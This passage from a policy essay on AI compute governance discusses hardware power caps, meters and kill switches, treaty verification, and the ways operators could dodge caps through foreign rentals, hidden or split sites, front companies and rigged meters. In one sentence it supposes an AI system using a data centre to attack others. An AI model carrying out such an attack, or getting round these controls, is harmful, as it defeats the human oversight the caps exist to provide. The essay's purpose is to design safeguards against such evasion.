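*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* divides compute governance into setting rules, enforcing them and checking compliance, and compares it to income tax. An employer deducts tax before paying wages, and auditors look for fraud afterwards. A power cap resembles the deduction because it acts before a breach can grow. Audits are still needed because the cap works only on machines that the verifier knows about.

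An international body would have to approve a design, supervise its manufacture, and keep a register of chip factories, relevant chips and data centres, as Aarne and Petrie describe for their more complex guarantee processor. It would also decide which chips the agreement covers. Aarne and Petrie distinguish agreements that only verify what each side does from those in which the hardware enforces rules. A meter that reports to inspectors fits the first kind, and an automatic cut-off fits the second.

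Choosing a unit for the cap is harder in a treaty than in a domestic law, because equal limits in watts favour the state with more efficient chips. If one state's accelerators perform 1.75 times as many operations per joule as its rival's, it can do as much computation with 100 megawatts as the rival can with 175. Negotiators could set a different power limit for each chip model, but they would then have to test every new model and agree on a limit for it.

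*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) assesses what governments would need for a coordinated halt to dangerous AI work. According to the paper, tracking chip shipments and inspecting data centres are technically ready, moving AI chips into declared data centres would take significant effort, and control mechanisms built into chips have no working prototypes. This suggests a treaty should begin with a register and inspections, then add external meters, and leave built-in controls for later.

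One of the plans they consider would halt production of new AI chips instead of imposing caps. They argue that rival states could easily verify a halt because only a few dozen factories make advanced chips. Unlike a halt, a power cap also limits accelerators already in use, while letting the parties keep using them for permitted work. The two measures could support each other, since a cap is easier to monitor when nobody is adding machines.

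A treaty also has to cover withdrawal. If a state announces that it is leaving, its devices could remain in place for an agreed notice period to give the other states time to respond. The departing state could still remove the devices by force, but the others would know because the readings would stop.

### Work that moves or spreads out

The British government objected to a kill switch on the grounds that a shutdown in Britain would achieve little if the same AI systems remained available or in development elsewhere. A national power cap has the same serious problem. A large data centre cannot move quickly, but a company can rent accelerators abroad and copy its work to them.

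How strong this objection is depends on what the cap is for. A local cap helps stop an AI system from using a particular data centre to attack others, even when other countries have no cap. But if the purpose is to prevent anyone from training a model above a certain capability, one country's cap mostly moves the training abroad, though it could still cause some delay if accelerators there are scarce or expensive.

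An operator might also hide machines within the country. Ansari notes that infrared images can reveal undeclared data centres by their heat. A register of chip sales would provide another check by helping to show whether any accelerators were missing from declared sites. Aarne and Petrie accept that small amounts of computing power would escape, but think this would probably not prevent an agreement from controlling the most powerful models. Their argument will weaken as training becomes more efficient. A cluster of 1,000 H100s already draws no more power than some ordinary factories.

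Splitting training across sites is less effective for evading a power cap than for evading a rule aimed at large clusters, because ten capped sites training one model still cannot draw more than their combined limits. But a size threshold would leave smaller sites uncapped. If a law covered only sites above 10 megawatts, a company could run twenty 9-megawatt sites and draw 180 megawatts.

Counting all of an owner's machines together closes that gap, but a customer can also rent from many owners. Ansari describes a proposal in which cloud providers count each customer's chip-hours and issue a warning when the total approaches a threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. The providers would also have to identify their customers and share the totals with a regulator, because no provider can see what a customer rents elsewhere. Sharing totals between countries would be harder,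 and a customer could rent through front companies. Distributed training is therefore mainly a reason to set a low size threshold and keep good rental records.

### The years before built-in caps are common

If chip companies began work in December 2026, built-in caps would become common sometime between mid-2032 and the end of 2034, based on the CNAS estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for wide deployment. Ansari warns that the opportunity may not last that long. Governments can impose such mechanisms partly because few companies make advanced chips, and that concentration may decline over a similar period.

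Once chips with built-in caps were available, rapid growth would reduce the share of computing power that came from older chips. Barnett and colleagues cite a 2025 forecast that the world's AI computing power would grow tenfold in two years. If that happened after a rule took effect, and every new chip had a built-in cap, the older chips would provide only about a tenth of the total. But they would include all the accelerators in use when the rule began, and their owners could gather them for an unmonitored training run.

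Meters and switches outside the chip could cover these machines much sooner. At a hypothetical site with 10,000 accelerators in 1,250 servers, technicians who fitted a meter and a contactor to 20 servers a day would finish in about nine weeks. Manufacturing and approving the equipment would take longer than installing it, and the verifier would also have to record baselines and trace every supply cable.

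A domestic law could introduce the equipment in stages:

| Time after the law takes effect | Requirement |
|---|---|
| 6 months | Owners register their accelerators and store readings from existing building meters |
| 18 months | New sites have tested server meters and switches before they connect to the grid |
| 3 years | Existing sites install the same equipment, starting with the largest |
| When available | New accelerators have built-in caps |

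The building meters would provide only coarse information at first, but they could show that a supposedly idle site was drawing 50 megawatts. Adding server switches would also make a power limit enforceable. The retrofitted equipment would rely heavily on inspections, and it would not protect a stolen accelerator or lower the hidden-compute bound.

Aarne and Petrie expect an international body to begin similarly, with a "better-than-nothing interim standard" that uses existing technology. Such a standard could easily become permanent once companies had paid for the equipment. The law should therefore give each design's approval an expiry date and require the verifier to test the design against current attacks before renewing the approval.

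### Foreign control and abuse of power

A state may refuse to let a rival's equipment control its data centres, and it may also resist outside inspection on principle. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, says the British government's new clause gives it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. A government that wants such powers abroad should expect others to demand the same access to its own companies.

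Aarne and Petrie suggest that two rival blocs could each supply a security processor for the same device, which would lock if the two processors disagreed. The duplication might raise the extra cost from 5 percent to 10 percent. Each bloc could also design the enclosures for the other's chips, since it would want them to be hard to open. They would not have a bloc design the processor that handles licences for its rival's chips, because it could hide a flaw that let it restrict them. A bloc that designed the controller for its rival's power cap could hide the same kind of flaw.

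If two rival blocs each supply a meter, the states must decide whether one meter or both must show an excess before the switch opens. If one is enough, a bloc could rig its meter to stop the other's machines. If both are required, a state could rig its own so that the cap is never enforced. When the purpose is to limit training, a reasonable compromise would be to hold the server at reduced power for up to 24 hours after the meters disagree, while inspectors from both sides test them. If the states cannot accept that, they can still agree on meters without a switch and deal with any excess through diplomacy.

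A government could also abuse a cap at home. Split keys and a minimum limit make the switch harder to misuse, but officials could still give a critic's company an unfairly low baseline. The law should require the same published method for every operator and let a court compare the results. Reports to the legislature would help too. The British amendment would require a report within seven days of a shutdown order, followed by a debate. The American bill would also require a report but sets no deadline.

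Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that their measures would greatly expand international authority over AI development, but they argue that regulating dangerous AI after its release would require more invasive measures, if it were possible at all. This is a good reason to act early, but it does not protect anyone from an abusive official, whereas time limits would give some protection. Aarne and Petrie consider rule updates that expire, with an agreed set of basic rules to fall back on. Under a power cap, an emergency reduction could end after 30 days and the earlier limit return, unless the legislature voted to keep the lower one.
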